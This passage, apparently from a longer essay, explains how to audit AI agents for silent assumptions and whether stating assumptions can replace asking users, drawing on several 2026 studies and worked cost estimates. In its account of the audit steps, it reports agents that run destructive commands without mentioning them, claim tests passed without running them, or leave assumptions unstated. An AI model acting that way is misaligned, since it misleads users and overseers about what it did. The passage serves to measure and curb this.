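Planted problems can't reveal how often an agent makes important choices silently in real work. To find out, someone has to examine runs in which it asked nothing. An audit could work like this:

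1. Draw a random sample of runs without questions. Include some runs with questions too, because an agent may ask about duplicates and then guess which phone number to keep.
2. List the choices the agent made for the user.
3. Mark the choices it reported.
4. Cut the log just before each choice, and have a judge apply the foresight standard to what the agent knew at that point.
5. Rerun the session from there to see whether a good result was luck.

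For the second step, *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) offers a definition that auditors could adapt. A program makes an implicit assumption when it behaves as if something the request doesn't state were true, and at least one alternative would also satisfy the request but make the program behave differently. By this definition, 180 programs written from ambiguous requests contained 676 assumptions, between two and five each. In one example, a login system stores passwords using an outdated method called MD5. It passes every functional test, and the user may never find out that the passwords are poorly protected.

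Wu also had open-source models list the assumptions. The best score was 0.82 on a measure that combines precision and recall, but it fell to 0.66 when each description also had to identify the same design decision as the reference list. So a model can draft the list, but a person should check it.

Asking an agent how it usually behaves is no substitute for observing what it does. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models' descriptions of their usual behavior with how they behaved on everyday tasks. The models correctly named their most common behavior for 51% of the 23 traits, compared with 33% for random answers.

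In the third step, the auditor compares the agent's final message with the log. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) automates part of this for coding agents by counting runs in which the agent used a destructive command without mentioning it, or claimed that tests had passed without running any. The auditor also has to judge whether the user could recognize the agent's choice from the message. For example, a user who reads "Removed 40 duplicates" can't tell whether the records still exist somewhere.

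The fourth step separates choices that called for a question from those that needed only a report and those that needed neither. Only the first group counts against recall. Without this step, every choice of font or file name would count as a missed question.

Reruns can help show whether a correct result came from a guess. Suppose the agent archived the duplicate records and the user was happy. The developer restores the session and runs it ten more times. If the agent deletes the records in three of those runs, the original result was partly luck. If it archives them every time, it may be following the company's policy, or it may archive regardless of the policy. The developer can test this by changing the policy in the copied files to "delete". If the agent still archives the records, it isn't following the policy. If there is no policy, the judge has to estimate the risk from what similar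 users wanted.

A fairly small audit can reveal a drop in recall. If the opening example is scaled up to 10,000 tasks, the agent after training asks 500 questions, all necessary, and finishes the other 9,500 tasks without asking. Auditors read 200 of the runs without questions and find that 53 needed one, which suggests the agent missed about 2,500 questions. Estimated recall is 500 out of 3,000, or 17%, with a range of about 14% to 21%. The same audit before training would have given a range of roughly 47% to 62%. These ranges account only for sampling error, so mistakes by the auditors would add to the uncertainty.

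### When a stated assumption is enough

An agent that doesn't ask can still tell the user what it assumed. Song and colleagues ran 18 recent models on 86 everyday tasks and found that the models differed widely in how often they did this. A model judge labelled how each agent handled the first missing fact that could change the result. The agent could ask and wait, ask while continuing, state an assumption, make one silently, or leave out that part of the work.

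Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, except the smaller versions. Qwen's and Google's models often left them unstated. In one of the paper's examples, a person who relies on public transport might book accommodation based on a travel plan, then discover that the plan was written for someone with a car. The model could have prevented this without asking a question, by stating the assumption in one sentence of the plan.

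This works only if users notice the sentence. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people using a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first study, participants asked how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. In six cases the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of the six participants noticed, and none of those three got the right answer.

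The final study compared the agent's ordinary step-by-step log with a display that also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence. Each participant judged four answers with each display, and half of the answers were wrong.

| Measure | Ordinary log | With requirements and assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Time to correctly reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
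| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display. The small rise in correct judgments with the new display came entirely from two good answers that people had rejected when using the ordinary log. The new display helped participants work faster, but it also made them more confident when they missed an error.

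The result may be too pessimistic about stated assumptions. The display put green ticks beside requirements the agent believed it had met, and the researchers suspect that the ticks increased participants' confidence even when the agent was wrong. Participants were also checking someone else's tasks. A user who always deletes duplicates would probably react to "I archived the duplicates" more quickly than a stranger would. On the other hand, participants knew they were looking for mistakes, while a busy user may not read the message at all.

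The miss rate determines how often a statement can replace a question. Suppose, as before, that a wrong default takes 10 minutes to fix if the user notices the statement and 60 if they don't. If users miss statements at roughly the study's rate of 11 in 24, a wrong default that the agent reports takes about 33 minutes to fix on average, compared with 3 minutes for asking.

| Chance that the default is wrong | Silent assumption | Stated assumption | Question |
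|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.2 minutes | 0.7 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 7% | 4.2 minutes | 2.3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| 20% | 12 minutes | 6.6 minutes | 3 minutes |

When the agent could state its assumption instead of asking, the threshold for asking rises from 5% to about 9%. At a risk of 20%, stating the assumption would be as good as asking only if users missed at most one wrong assumption in ten. A developer can measure the miss rate by counting how many of the wrong assumptions the agent reported the user didn't correct.

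Stated assumptions are more useful when each one is linked to the lines of code that depend on it. Wu's system does this, so a developer can change one assumption and regenerate only those lines, although this doesn't always handle effects elsewhere in the program. A user may read two assumptions but might miss the one about duplicates in a list of 30, so the agent should put the choices most likely to matter first.

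A statement can't replace a question if the decision belongs to the user, or if the harm happens before the user reads the statement. By then, the agent may have emailed the customers, or another department may have used the table. For duplicates that the agent can easily restore, "I archived these, and you can undo it here" may be enough. If the agent is about to delete the only copy of something, it should ask first.
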